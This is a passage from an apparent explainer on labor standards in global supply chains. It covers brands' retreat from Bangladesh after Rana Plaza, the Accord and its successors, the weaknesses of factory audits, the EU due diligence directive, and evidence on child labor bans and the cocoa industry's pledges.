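Koenig and Poncet (2019), in *Reputation and (un)fair trade*, used French customs records from 2010 to 2015 to see whether buyers left Bangladesh after the collapse. Activists had named 29 retailers as customers of the Rana Plaza factories, and nine importers in the records belonged to that group. Koenig and Poncet compared the nine importers' monthly imports from Bangladesh and elsewhere, before and after the collapse, with those of other French companies that bought clothes from Bangladesh. The data covered 1,095 companies in all.

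Koenig and Poncet (2021) report in *The effect of the Rana Plaza collapse on multinational firms' imports* that the named companies' imports from Bangladesh fell by 37 percent relative to those of other importers. The named companies' total imports did not fall, and they bought relatively more from Portugal, Morocco and Turkey, which are closer to France and have a safer reputation.

This is displacement, caused by public blame rather than the cost of repairs. Companies that joined the Accord or the Alliance but had not bought from Rana Plaza showed no similar decline, and total French imports from Bangladesh kept growing. Naming a brand can evidently lead it to leave the workers whose conditions caused the scandal. To prevent this, the Accord required brands to keep up their orders, but only for two years.

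### Did the safety rules cost jobs?

Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, also used a synthetic control but reached a much more worrying conclusion. They estimated that the response to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3 percent fewer garment factories and 28.3 percent fewer garment workers by 2016. Powell explained in a column for the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, that these losses are relative to expected growth. With about 4 million people in the industry, the estimate implies roughly 1.6 million fewer jobs than expected.

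Higher safety costs could well have slowed hiring, and some factories did close. Powell counts 156 closures under the Accord, though the Accord was partly meant to shut buildings that owners would not repair.

Safety costs alone can't easily explain the size of the estimate. Scott Nova's ten cents a garment would have raised $700 million a year, about 2.5 percent of the $28.1 billion that Bangladesh earned from clothing exports in 2017. A cost increase of that size could lose factories some orders, but it would be surprising if it eliminated more than a quarter of the industry's jobs while worldwide imports from Bangladesh kept rising. The minimum wage rose in the same period, and some named brands moved orders away. Factories also adopted labor-saving technology, which they might have done anyway.

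Grier and colleagues' results suggest that the disaster and the response to it slowed hiring, but they do not show that the safety rules caused the whole gap. Boudreau's finding of no job losses does not show that the rules had no effect on hiring, because it concerns safety committees, which cost far less than sprinkler systems.

### Factories outside the agreements

By Powell's figures, the two agreements together covered about 40 percent of Bangladesh's garment factories but 75 percent of its garment workers, so the average covered factory had about four and a half times as many workers as the average factory outside. As in Cambodia, exporters often pass orders to smaller workshops, where pay is lower and work is more dangerous. The agreements listed the factories that supplied their members, but a workshop that secretly took subcontracted work could stay off the list.

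In 2025 at least 16 people died in a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka. The International Accord blamed locked exits. None of its brands had listed the factory as a supplier, and IndustriALL reports that the body running the inspections confirmed the factory was outside the program. Workers there faced the same danger that had killed people before 2013, but the fire does not show that the program had pushed work into that building.

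Government inspectors are responsible for factories that the brands do not cover. In July 2026 they stopped production at three garment factories over building safety (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*). Bangladesh ratified two ILO safety conventions in 2025, including Convention No. 155, but IndustriALL's *Bangladesh’s roadmap is stalling* warns that ratification alone does not protect anyone.

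### From the Accord to a Bangladeshi council

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and most of its members joined a successor called Nirapon. Ahsan and Iqbal say Nirapon left Bangladesh in 2021, but Boudreau describes it as still operating in mid-2023. The brands and unions in the Accord wanted it to continue, but the government and the factory owners' association objected, and Bangladesh's High Court threatened to close the Accord's Dhaka office.

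On June 1, 2020, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the inspections. Brands, unions and factory owners each hold a third of the seats on its board, whereas owners had no vote in the Accord. In 2021 unions feared that the new arrangement would leave the brands with only voluntary promises. Babul Akter, a union leader, told Rappler (2021) that without a binding agreement there would be another Rana Plaza. That August, brands and unions signed the International Accord, which kept the brands legally bound while the council inspected the factories.

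Giving owners a say may make the program easier for the industry to accept, but they now help govern inspections of their own factories. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Excessive employer influence is weakening worker safety protections in Bangladesh’s garment industry* reports that the council has weakened its procedure for punishing factories and delayed a program to prevent boiler explosions. It also says that some factories expelled for refusing repairs still export, even to brands that signed the Accord. The group is not neutral, since it helped create the old system and wants to restore the unions' position in it. But if the group is right about the expelled factories, some brands are breaking their promise not to buy from them, which gave the agreement its power.

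Owners have also resisted attempts to extend the program beyond safety. Workers had made more than 4,000 complaints through its safety hotline, and in October 2025 the council's board decided to also accept complaints about wages, contracts and union rights. The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025) reports that the exporters' association told its members not to respond to these new complaints. By February 2026 the expansion was on hold.

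Pakistan has had its own agreement since 2023. In 2012, seven months before the Rana Plaza collapse, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Brands and unions renewed the Pakistan Accord from January 2026, with an automatic extension to the end of 2029. More than 100 brands signed, but IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* says that four refused, including Hugo Boss and LPP. Activists had named LPP, a Polish company, as a Rana Plaza customer.

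By September 2026, a record 300 brands had signed the International Accord. According to the Accord, they buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. Its general agreement renews automatically, but the part that covers Bangladesh runs only until December 31, 2026. In April, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate an extension. By November, protests over pay had closed 147 Bangladeshi factories, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment-makers threaten to quit wage talks* (2026). Workers were demanding that the minimum wage rise from 12,500 taka a month to 30,000, but the safety agreement gives them no way to settle that dispute.

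## What do private codes, audits and certificates achieve?

The brands that signed the Accord gave unions the right to take them to arbitration. Most buyers have promised less. They adopt a private code, which is a voluntary set of labor rules for their suppliers, and check compliance through social audits. They or their suppliers usually pay an outside firm to do the audits. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights* reports that private auditors are more likely than government inspectors to visit garment and electronics factories from Vietnam to Honduras. The auditors' trade association puts the industry's income at more than $300 million a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022).

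### From notice to report

A buyer usually starts an audit by picking the factory and the code. The factory may learn the exact date weeks ahead, learn only a range of dates, or get no notice. One auditor or a small team then spends between half a day and a few days walking through the building, checking pay and time records, and interviewing managers and workers. The auditors report to whoever hired them and list what the factory should correct. They can't order those corrections, so making them is up to the factory and its buyers. A factory that wants a certificate gets time to correct its faults first, and the certificate lasts six months to three years.

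Managers who know the date of an audit can send underage workers home, coach the others and prepare a second set of books that shows legal hours and pay. Consultants sell help with this. *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles 2021) reviews a book by Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University that describes such coaching in China.

Workers who speak openly to auditors inside the factory risk punishment, and auditors are not paid for the time it takes to interview them elsewhere. When ELEVATE, an auditing firm, surveyed workers in Bangladesh, 30 percent said they had seen or experienced sexual harassment. Its audits in the same period recorded inhumane treatment of any kind in 0.18 percent of cases. The difference between counting workers and counting audit findings can hardly explain so large a gap.

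At one large supplier to 70 brands, an audit cost between $645 and $3,700, and the brand made the factory pay nearly half the time. A thorough investigation costs far more. An auditor told Human Rights Watch about one that took 100 staff days at an Asian manufacturer and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. He said brands order such work when they face front-page news or an American import ban.

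### Ali Enterprises

On August 20, 2012, the Italian company RINA gave an SA8000 certificate to Ali Enterprises, a jeans factory in Karachi. SA8000 is a standard owned by the New York nonprofit Social Accountability International. Two inspectors had found that the factory met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety, according to *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (2012). Three weeks after the certification, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers, many of whom had been trapped behind locked exits.

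KiK, a German discount chain and the factory's main customer, said in a statement published as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that before these inspectors came, an independent firm had audited the factory four times, until it found no more fire safety problems. The last audit was in December 2011. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. The group also says that RINA subcontracted the August audit.

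According to a statement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, RINA maintains that the factory met the standard when auditors saw it, about two months before the fire, and that conditions then changed. That is possible for the exits, since a manager can lock a door in seconds. But if exits can change that quickly, a certificate that lasts for years gives a buyer very little evidence that workers can get out. Survivors also described barred windows, which are harder to explain as a sudden change.

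Others have blamed sabotage, including a former head of the local industrial association quoted in Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*. In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire over an extortion demand. Arson alone would not explain why so many people could not escape. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case* cites a computer simulation in which the building's safety faults kept workers from getting out in time.

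The certificate itself may have done harm. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fight for justice continues eight years on from garment factory fire* includes the argument that neither the owners nor KiK had a reason to improve a factory that was already certified. Nobody can know what they would have spent on improvements without the certificate. But the owners' lawyer used it in their defense, and KiK said it had placed its orders in good faith.

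### Who runs the schemes?

SA8000 competes with schemes that companies run themselves, such as amfori BSCI, a program of mostly European retailers and importers. The Fair Labor Association grew out of talks that the Clinton administration held with clothing brands and activists in the 1990s. Students and unions thought it was too close to the brands, and in 2000 they helped set up the Worker Rights Consortium, which investigates factories that make clothes with university logos. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' group, started the Fair Food Program in Florida's tomato fields and has signed contracts with large food buyers.

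| Scheme | Who governs it | Who inspects | What triggers a penalty | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA8000 | A nonprofit advised by companies and labor groups | Accredited firms that the factory hires | Uncorrected violations can cost the factory its certificate | Workers and other interested parties |
| amfori BSCI | Member companies | Approved auditing firms | A poor grade, but each buyer decides what to do about it | Workers, in countries where the scheme has a complaints channel |
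| Fair Labor Association | Companies, universities and civil society groups | Assessors who visit a sample of suppliers | A brand that neglects its duties can lose its accreditation | Anyone |
| Worker Rights Consortium | University officials, students and labor experts | Its own staff, usually after a complaint | Published findings, after which a university can end a brand's license | Workers, unions and others |
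| Fair Food Program | The farmworkers' group, through contracts with buyers | A separate monitoring council | A farm that breaks the rules and fails to correct this loses its sales to all participating buyers | Any worker, through a 24-hour hotline |

An investigation that starts with a complaint can uncover what a scheduled visit misses, because the worker has already said where to look. But it reaches only places where somebody dares to complain. The Fair Food Program therefore combines its hotline with regular inspections and teaches workers their rights during paid time. Buyers also pay a small premium on each pound of tomatoes, and growers pass this money on to their workers. The program's contracts bind buyers, as the Accord's do. The program has an advantage over clothing schemes because buyers can't move a tomato field to another country, although they can buy Mexican tomatoes.

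### Why strict auditors lose customers

Suppose a factory needs $50,000 of repairs, and its buyer will accept a certificate from either of two auditing firms. The strict firm charges $3,700 and insists on the repairs, so its certificate costs the owner $53,700 in total. The lenient firm overlooks the repairs and charges $645. If most owners choose the lenient firm, the strict one has to relax its standards or lose customers. The auditors are then in the same position as the governments in the two-country game.

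A buyer could stop this by rejecting lenient certificates, but it would have to know which ones are lenient, and auditing firms rarely publish their reports. A buyer that mainly wants protection from criticism may also prefer not to find out. A certifier risks its reputation if a factory it approved burns down, but fires are rare and it collects fees every year.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides the best evidence on what auditors report. It uses records of 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares audits of the same factory to separate the effect of the audit team from lasting differences between factories. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

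| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 8 percent fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4 percent fewer |
| The team included both men and women, not only men | 7 percent more |
| The team's best-trained member had taken one more course | 2 percent more |
| The factory got no notice | No clear difference |

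If these effects combine as the statistical model assumes, a mixed-gender team with no returning auditor, paid by the buyer, reports about a fifth more violations than an all-male team that includes a returning auditor and is paid by the factory. This difference matters, but it is much smaller than the gap between ELEVATE's audits and its survey. Better teams would still miss most of what coached workers hide. Short and colleagues also had to leave out union rights, because auditors interpret those rules differently from country to country.

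*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 study by Duflo and colleagues, tested a way to make pollution audits more honest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories then polluted less. The same approach might achieve less in garment factories, because pollution is easier to measure than harassment and a state regulator could punish the factories in Gujarat.

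### Do conditions improve over time?

In the data from Short and colleagues, auditors recorded 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. Either the factories had improved or their managers had learned how to pass audits. Most research on private codes can't distinguish between these explanations, because researchers measure working conditions with the same audits they are trying to evaluate.

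Cornell researchers examined 40,458 factory audits in 13 countries over seven years and judged about 45 percent of them unreliable, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, the share was more than half. The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the others, so the errors made factories look better than they were.

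Richard Locke and colleagues studied audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone brought limited improvement. Conditions improved much more where Nike also helped factories schedule their work and run more efficiently, though Nike may have chosen to help the more promising factories. In *The Promise and Limits of Private Power* (2013), Locke concluded that private codes cannot replace government enforcement and work best alongside it.

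Kuruvilla's 2021 book is more pessimistic. Factories with better audit scores or longer relationships with a buyer did not comply better. Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling* summarizes a study by Kuruvilla and others of Chinese factories that supplied two brands. Compliance on wages, hours, overtime pay and social security was no better where the brand bought a larger share of the factory's output. This is surprising because such a brand should have more power over the factory. One explanation is that brands seldom use that power. Their compliance departments tend to be short of money, work separately from the people who place orders, and have little say over where orders go.

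### Prices, deadlines and rewards

A buyer's orders can make its own code impossible to follow. Suppose a factory sews 5,000 shirts in an eight-hour day and has 20 working days for an order of 100,000. The buyer approves the color five days late but keeps the shipping date. The workers now have 15 days, so they must work 10 hours and 40 minutes a day, or 64 hours in a six-day week. Many codes limit the week to 60 hours. The owner can ship late and pay a penalty, record the true hours and fail the audit, or falsify the records.

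Low prices have a similar effect. In a 2016 ILO survey of 1,454 suppliers in 87 countries, 39 percent said they had accepted orders priced below their production costs. A supplier in that position can hire a coach to help it pass an audit for much less than it costs to fix the building. Human Rights Watch found that auditors rarely look into prices, since they inspect the factory and not the buyer's contracts.

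Compliance does seem to bring factories some extra orders. In *Does Compliance Pay?* (2018), Distelhorst and Locke followed about 2,000 manufacturers in 36 countries that sold to one large trading company. Those that came into compliance received about 4 percent more in annual purchases. For a factory that sells the company $10 million of goods at a 5 percent profit, that would add $20,000 a year in profit. This would pay for fire drills and first-aid training, but at that rate David Hasanat would need 25 years to recover the cost of his sprinklers.

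### Responsible sourcing in Costa Rica

Audits are a poor measure of what codes achieve, so Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible Sourcing*, used tax and payroll records. They searched for labor codes among 481 multinationals with subsidiaries in Costa Rica and found 165 occasions since 2009 when one introduced new requirements. They compared companies already supplying that multinational with companies that supplied others.

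Four years later, suppliers subject to a new code had 7 percent lower sales and 6 percent fewer employees than they would otherwise have had. Monthly earnings rose by 1.5 percent on average and by 4.5 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers. But suppliers cut low-paid jobs relative to better-paid ones, and even their sales to the multinational that had imposed the code fell. This is compatible with Distelhorst and Locke's 4 percent figure, because a supplier can gain orders by complying better than others under the same code while all of them lose business to companies without a code.

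To estimate the effect on all workers, Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results. They found that the codes raised the cost of low-wage labor by about 12 percent and that multinationals absorbed most of the increase. The roughly 30 percent of low-wage workers who already had jobs at affected suppliers gained 8.1 percent in real income. The rest lost 3.1 percent, because jobs at those suppliers became scarcer and local prices rose. The country as a whole gained 0.2 percent.

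These national figures are less certain than the measured effects on sales and pay. *Responsible sourcing* (2021), an earlier draft of the same study, concluded that the gains went mainly to low-wage workers and reduced inequality, but the later version no longer finds gains for most of those workers. The records also miss informal jobs and do not measure accidents avoided. Costa Rica is a middle-income country where many of the affected companies sell services, so the results may not apply to garment factories in Bangladesh.

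### Fair Trade coffee

Fair Trade certificates work differently, because they guarantee a minimum price as well as setting conditions. In *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (2022), Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn studied Costa Rican coffee producers from 1999 to 2014. Certified producers received higher prices and earned more, especially when the world price fell below the guaranteed minimum. Farm owners gained, partly at the expense of the middlemen who buy and process coffee. The price guarantee applies to coffee sales, not wages, and unskilled hired workers, who do much of the picking, did not clearly gain.

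### Europe's due diligence law

The weakness of voluntary codes led some governments to require companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and act on them, a duty called due diligence. France passed the first broad law of this kind in 2017, and Germany's took effect in 2023. The European Union adopted its own, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in May 2024.

The directive applies to buyers, including foreign ones with large enough sales in the EU, so a company can't escape it by moving orders to another country. Its large rivals have the same duties but smaller ones don't, so how much undercutting remains possible depends on the size limit.

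On February 26, 2025, nine months after the law was adopted, the European Commission proposed cutting it back. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) records that governments and the European Parliament agreed on a text in December 2025. The amended directive took effect on March 18, 2026.

| | As adopted in 2024 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of EU companies covered | 1,000 employees and €450 million in sales | 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in sales |
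| Corporate groups covered in the EU | About 3,400 | 974 |
| Highest fine | At least 5 percent of worldwide sales | 3 percent of worldwide sales |
| Victims' claims for damages | EU-wide liability rule | Left to each country's law |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 2029 |

The count of 974 comes from *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD*, by the Dutch research group SOMO. Adding groups based outside the EU brings the total to 1,447, of which 182 are American. SOMO points out that the law still covers the largest companies, which tend to have the most power over suppliers. But Frank Bold warns in *How has Omnibus 1 impacted the CSDDD* that much of the textile industry is no longer covered.

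The European Union's amended directive also lightens companies' duties. Companies can begin with information that is reasonably available, which generally means not questioning their suppliers. They need to look closely only where abuses seem most likely and most severe, and they face no penalty for missing one if they followed the procedure. If a supplier is linked to severe abuse and all other measures fail, the company must suspend the relationship while working with the supplier toward a solution. This is gentler on workers than a sudden exit like the one some French importers made from Bangladesh.

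Companies may also rely on information from industry schemes. This saves a factory from answering the same questions for dozens of buyers, but it could bring back the audits whose failures helped to justify the law. Human Rights Watch wants regulators not to accept an audit or certificate as sufficient proof of due diligence. Otherwise a company could defend itself by pointing to one, as the owners of Ali Enterprises tried to do.

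The loss of the liability rule could matter most to people like the families in Karachi. A survivor and relatives of the dead sued KiK in Germany, but in 2019 a court in Dortmund dismissed the case because the deadline under Pakistani law had passed. The 2024 directive would have made EU countries apply their own liability rules even when foreign law governed a claim. Countries may still do so, as Rühl urges in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (2026). If only some do, a victim's chances will depend on where the buyer has its headquarters.

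Opposition to the EU's due diligence law has continued since the law was narrowed. In November 2026, American business groups told Senate leaders that it threatens the American economy and US sovereignty (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD*, 2026). The EU has already promised, in its Turnberry trade deal with the United States, that the law will not unduly restrict transatlantic trade (García Esteban, *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, 2026). China has meanwhile restricted the supply chain information that companies need to comply.

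## Do bans, boycotts and industry pledges against child labor help children?

Nearly every private code forbids child labor. If an auditor finds a twelve-year-old at a sewing machine, the factory may dismiss her, but she still has the same reason to work. In *The Economics of Child Labor*, Basu and Van (1998) argue that children usually work because their families are poor, not because their parents are selfish. They point out that even in very poor countries, families that can afford to keep their children out of work usually do.

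### When a ban can sustain itself

Basu and Van modeled what happens to wages when children stop working. Their two main assumptions were that parents send their children to work only if the family's other income is very low (the luxury axiom) and that employers can replace children with adults (the substitution axiom).

Suppose a town has 100 families, each with one adult and one child, and each needing $2 a day to get by. A child does half as much work as an adult for half the pay. When all the children work, labor is plentiful and adults earn only $1.50, so families need the child's 75 cents, which brings their income to $2.25. When no children work, labor is scarcer and adults earn $2.50, so parents don't need to send their children to work. Either situation can last. If one family keeps its child at home while everyone else's children work, the adult still earns $1.50 and the family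 falls short of the $2 it needs.

A complete ban moves this town from the low-wage situation to the high-wage one, and each family gains 25 cents a day. If the government later repealed the ban, parents would still keep their children at home. The extra wages come out of employers' profits. Basu and Van warn that if the employers are exporters with thin margins, the ban may shrink the industry and leave families worse off.

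In a poorer town, a ban may not raise wages enough to sustain itself. The table shows a hypothetical town where adults earn $1 and children 50 cents when everyone works. The town has 100 equal employers, and wages fall in a straight line as each one hires more labor.

| Share of employers under the ban | Adult's daily pay | Child's daily pay | Family income | Children working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
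| None | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 | All |
| 50 percent | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 | All |
| 80 percent | $1.20 | $0.10 | $1.30 | All |
| 100 percent | $1.40 | None | $1.40 | None |

The complete ban costs each family 10 cents a day, and parents would send their children back to work as soon as the law allowed. Families would gain if the ban raised the adult wage above $1.50. When the ban covers half of the employers, adults take the jobs there, children move to the other employers, and pay stays the same. When it covers 80 percent, the covered employers need more adults than the town has, so they bid up the adult wage. The children crowd into the remaining 20 percent, where their pay collapses. Families are then worse off than under either no ban or a complete one.

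An import ban is always partial because it covers only exported goods. In this example, a ban has no effect on pay until it covers two-thirds of employers, and few export industries are that large. If the model is right, an import ban will therefore mostly move children to other employers without changing how many work. Basu and Van treat all jobs as equally bad, but it matters a great deal to a child who has to change jobs whether the new one is more dangerous.

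### Bangladesh and the Harkin bill

In 1992, between 50,000 and 75,000 children under 14, mostly girls, worked in Bangladesh's garment factories, according to UNICEF's *State of the World's Children* (1997). Bangladeshi law already forbade this. That year the American senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to ban imports made with child labor, and some factories hid the children from American buyers or laid them off. Congress never passed the bill, but after Harkin reintroduced it in 1993, the threat of a ban led employers to dismiss about 50,000 children, roughly three-quarters of those in the industry.

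Opponents of such bans often say that many of these children became prostitutes. UNICEF, the most direct source for this claim, reported that follow-up visits by its staff, the ILO and local organizations found dismissed children in stone-crushing, street hustling and prostitution, all more dangerous than garment work. But it did not say how many children they found, how they chose whom to visit, or how many did each kind of work. ShahidulNews, reporting from Bangladesh, describes the same visits but mentions only stone-crushing and street hustling.

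Later writers made the claim sound better established than it was. Basu and Van took it from a 1995 newspaper commentary by Sarah Bachman. When Bachman repeated it in Mother Jones in 1999, she credited UNICEF researchers. In 2001 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that, according to the charity Oxfam, a significant number of the children "were forced into prostitution". People in an online forum thread, *Seeking reliable evidence*, searched for the Oxfam study but found the UNICEF report instead.

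In a 2014 Cato Institute paper, Benjamin Powell quotes Krugman and accuses the US Department of Labor of sugarcoating what happened. The department had written that most of the children were "widely thought" to have found work in other garment factories, small unregistered workshops or other industries. This account is less shocking but no better documented. Some children plausibly ended up in worse work, but nobody has shown what happened to most of them.

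In July 1995 the garment exporters' association signed an agreement with UNICEF and the ILO aimed at preventing more such dismissals. Factories would stop hiring children under 14 and would remove those they already employed within four months, but only after a survey and once each child had a school place. The children would receive a monthly stipend to make up for lost wages. Factories would also offer each child's job to a qualified adult in the family, which put Basu and Van's substitution axiom into practice.

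The survey found 10,500 children in 1,821 factories. By October 1996 more than 4,000 were in school, and a year later Foreign Policy in Focus put the figure at roughly 10,000. Even at the higher figure, the program seems to have missed most of the 50,000 children whom factories had dismissed before the agreement. The exporters pledged about $1 million, or $95 for each child in the survey, and UNICEF and the ILO were to provide the rest of the funding.

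### Soccer balls in Sialkot

Families in and around Sialkot, Pakistan, stitched most of the world's hand-sewn soccer balls. They did much of this work in village homes, where children sewed beside their parents and inspectors could not check on them. In February 1997, after bad publicity in the United States and Europe, local manufacturers agreed with the ILO and UNICEF to move the stitching into registered centers that monitors could visit. The program also offered schooling for the children and small loans for their families.

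The centers made child labor much easier to detect, but many women lost work too because they could not leave home or travel to the centers. The manufacturers later opened some centers for women only. Some home stitching continued after the work moved. In 2006 Nike dropped its main Sialkot supplier, Saga Sports, after finding that it had sent balls out to homes.

The economist Keith Maskus said that after France banned Pakistani soccer balls for the 1998 World Cup, many of the children in Sialkot who lost their work ended up begging or in prostitution. The thread *Seeking reliable evidence* traces the claim to his remarks in a book by Tomas Larsson, but its participants found no study supporting it.

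### India's ban and the risk of a fine

India's Child Labor Act of 1986 barred employers in listed industries, such as match manufacturing and construction, from hiring children under 14. It largely exempted farming and let families employ their own children. Employers who broke the law risked prison and a fine of at least 10,000 rupees, but a newspaper reported in 1994 that a fake age certificate cost 100 rupees.

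A weakly enforced ban on child labor can increase it, as Basu showed in 2005. Employers who may have to pay a fine or a bribe offer children less. Suppose a family needs $2 a day, the parents earn $1.60 together, and a child can earn 40 cents, so one child has to work. If the risk of fines cuts a child's pay to 20 cents, two children have to work.

Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2015), in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, looked for this effect in Indian employment surveys from before and after the law. They compared children aged 10 to 13 who had a sibling also under 14, whose pay the law was likely to reduce, with children of the same age who had an older sibling. After the ban, children with a sibling under 14 became 0.9 percentage points more likely to work relative to the others, an increase of about 8 percent over the earlier rate. Children's pay fell relative to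 adults', and fewer children went to school. The families' spending on food did not change, but they owned slightly less.

Child labor was declining across India in these years, so the law seems to have slowed that decline. Families with a second young child may also have been escaping poverty more slowly for other reasons. But that would not easily explain why the effect was larger in states where inspections were more likely and where the banned industries employed more people.

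Many bans may have no effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite Edmonds and Shrestha, who compared children around the legal working age in many developing countries and found no jump in employment at that age.

### Brazil

In December 1998 Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16 but exempted those who had already turned 14, so researchers could compare teenagers born weeks apart. Piza and Souza found that the change reduced paid work among boys. Bargain and Boutin found no clear effect overall, though child labor fell in places with more labor inspections. India's ban, by contrast, increased child labor more where inspections were more likely.

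Piza also studied the same people as adults. Bharadwaj and colleagues report his finding that white people benefited from the ban, while non-white people did worse. One possible reason is that white families were richer on average, so they could more easily replace a child's earnings and keep the child in school.

### Child labor clauses in trade agreements

Labor chapters in trade agreements often include a promise to end child labor. *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and colleagues, 2023) used surveys from 101 developing countries to track changes in the three years after agreements took effect. After agreements without a child labor clause, the share of 14- to 17-year-olds at work fell by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 15 percent. This fall was not statistically significant after accounting for changes over time that affected all countries.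 After agreements with a clause, the change was worse by 0.9 to 1.3 points. The clause may therefore have canceled a decline that trade would otherwise have brought, without adding many teenagers to the workforce.

The estimates for children under 14 were too imprecise to show whether more of them worked, and parents may hide illegal work from survey takers. But primary school enrollment was 0.3 to 1.2 points lower with a clause than without one.

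Abman and colleagues think the clauses worked much like India's ban, in that fines reduced what younger children could earn, so their older siblings had to work more. But the data do not show how any government carried out its clause, and governments have seldom enforced labor chapters, so probably few employers faced such fines within three years. The agreements with clauses may instead have created more factory jobs that teenagers could take. Households with children also gained income relative to others, which fits this explanation at least as well as the first.

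### Paying families to keep children in school

The studies of bans disagree partly because the bans affected families differently. A law that keeps children out of every workplace makes labor scarcer, which can raise their parents' pay. If the law only exposes employers to an occasional fine, they can still hire children, but at lower pay. Hong Kong nearly eliminated child labor with frequent inspections (more than 250,000 in 1986) and welfare benefits for poor families. It was also prosperous, and because it was almost entirely urban, its inspectors did not have to monitor millions of small farms.

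Families may also take their children out of work when their income rises, without any new ban. Abman and colleagues report that after Vietnam lifted limits on rice exports, child labor fell fastest where the price of rice rose most, although a higher price also made a child's work in the fields more valuable. Powell cites research that found little evidence that American minimum age laws between 1880 and 1910 contributed to the decline in child labor. UNICEF, by contrast, credits such laws and compulsory schooling with changing what Western societies considered acceptable.

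Payments tied to school attendance replace some of the income a family loses when a child stops working. Mexico's Progresa program paid parents to keep their children in school. Abman and colleagues report Doran's finding that the program reduced child labor and increased adult employment, as the substitution axiom predicts.

A cash payment can reduce child labor even if it is smaller than a child's wage. In Ecuador, Edmonds and Schady studied a cash transfer that the government awarded to poor mothers by lottery. It was worth less than a fifth of what a child typically earned in paid work, yet it led many families whose children were still in school to delay sending them to work. Cash without an attendance condition can therefore be enough for families who can almost afford to keep their children out of work. A condition matters more where parents could afford school but do not think it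 worthwhile.

Neither kind of payment helps much if the school is far away or useless. In Bangladesh, the organization BRAC ran neighborhood schools for poor children, with classes that lasted only two and a half hours a day and were scheduled around the farming seasons. UNICEF reports that over 95 percent of the children completed the three-year course. In a VoxEU column, the researchers who studied India's ban recommend cash transfers and spending on education as alternatives. These cost governments money every year, whereas a ban looks almost free because poor families bear much of its cost.

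### The chocolate companies' pledge

In June 2001, after reports of child slavery on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire, the US House of Representatives voted to fund a label for chocolate made without it. The chocolate industry lobbied against the plan before the Senate could act. In September, industry leaders signed a voluntary agreement, the Harkin–Engel Protocol, named after Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel. In a statement FoodBev published ten years later, campaigners described the agreement as a substitute for a law requiring "slave-free" labels.

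The protocol concerned the worst forms of child labor, which include slavery and trafficking but also dangerous work, such as clearing land with machetes or carrying very heavy loads. The companies kept needing more time:

| Deadline | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Standards for certifying that cocoa was free of the worst forms of child labor | The industry missed the deadline |
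| July 2008 | Certification covering half of the cocoa areas in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana | The industry published surveys of conditions, not proof about particular farms |
| End of 2010 | Certification covering all of those areas, with independent checks | Governments and companies replaced it with a new target |
| 2020 | 70 percent less of the worst forms of child labor in the two countries' cocoa sectors | Child labor had become more common since 2008–09 |

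### Counting children on cocoa farms

Researchers at Tulane University estimated that 1.75 million children were in child labor in cocoa in Ivory Coast and Ghana in 2008–09, and 2.12 million in 2013–14. NORC, a research group at the University of Chicago, estimated 1.56 million for 2018–19. The two groups sampled households and estimated the population differently, so the sharp drop between the last two totals may not reflect a real improvement.

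In a more consistent comparison by NORC, the share of children in farming households in cocoa areas who did child labor in cocoa rose from 31 percent in 2008–09 to 45 percent in 2018–19. The industry and both governments questioned the survey's methods, but even a large error would not explain the gap between this increase and the targeted 70 percent reduction. Cocoa production had also grown by about 60 percent, which drew in more families and made the target harder to reach.

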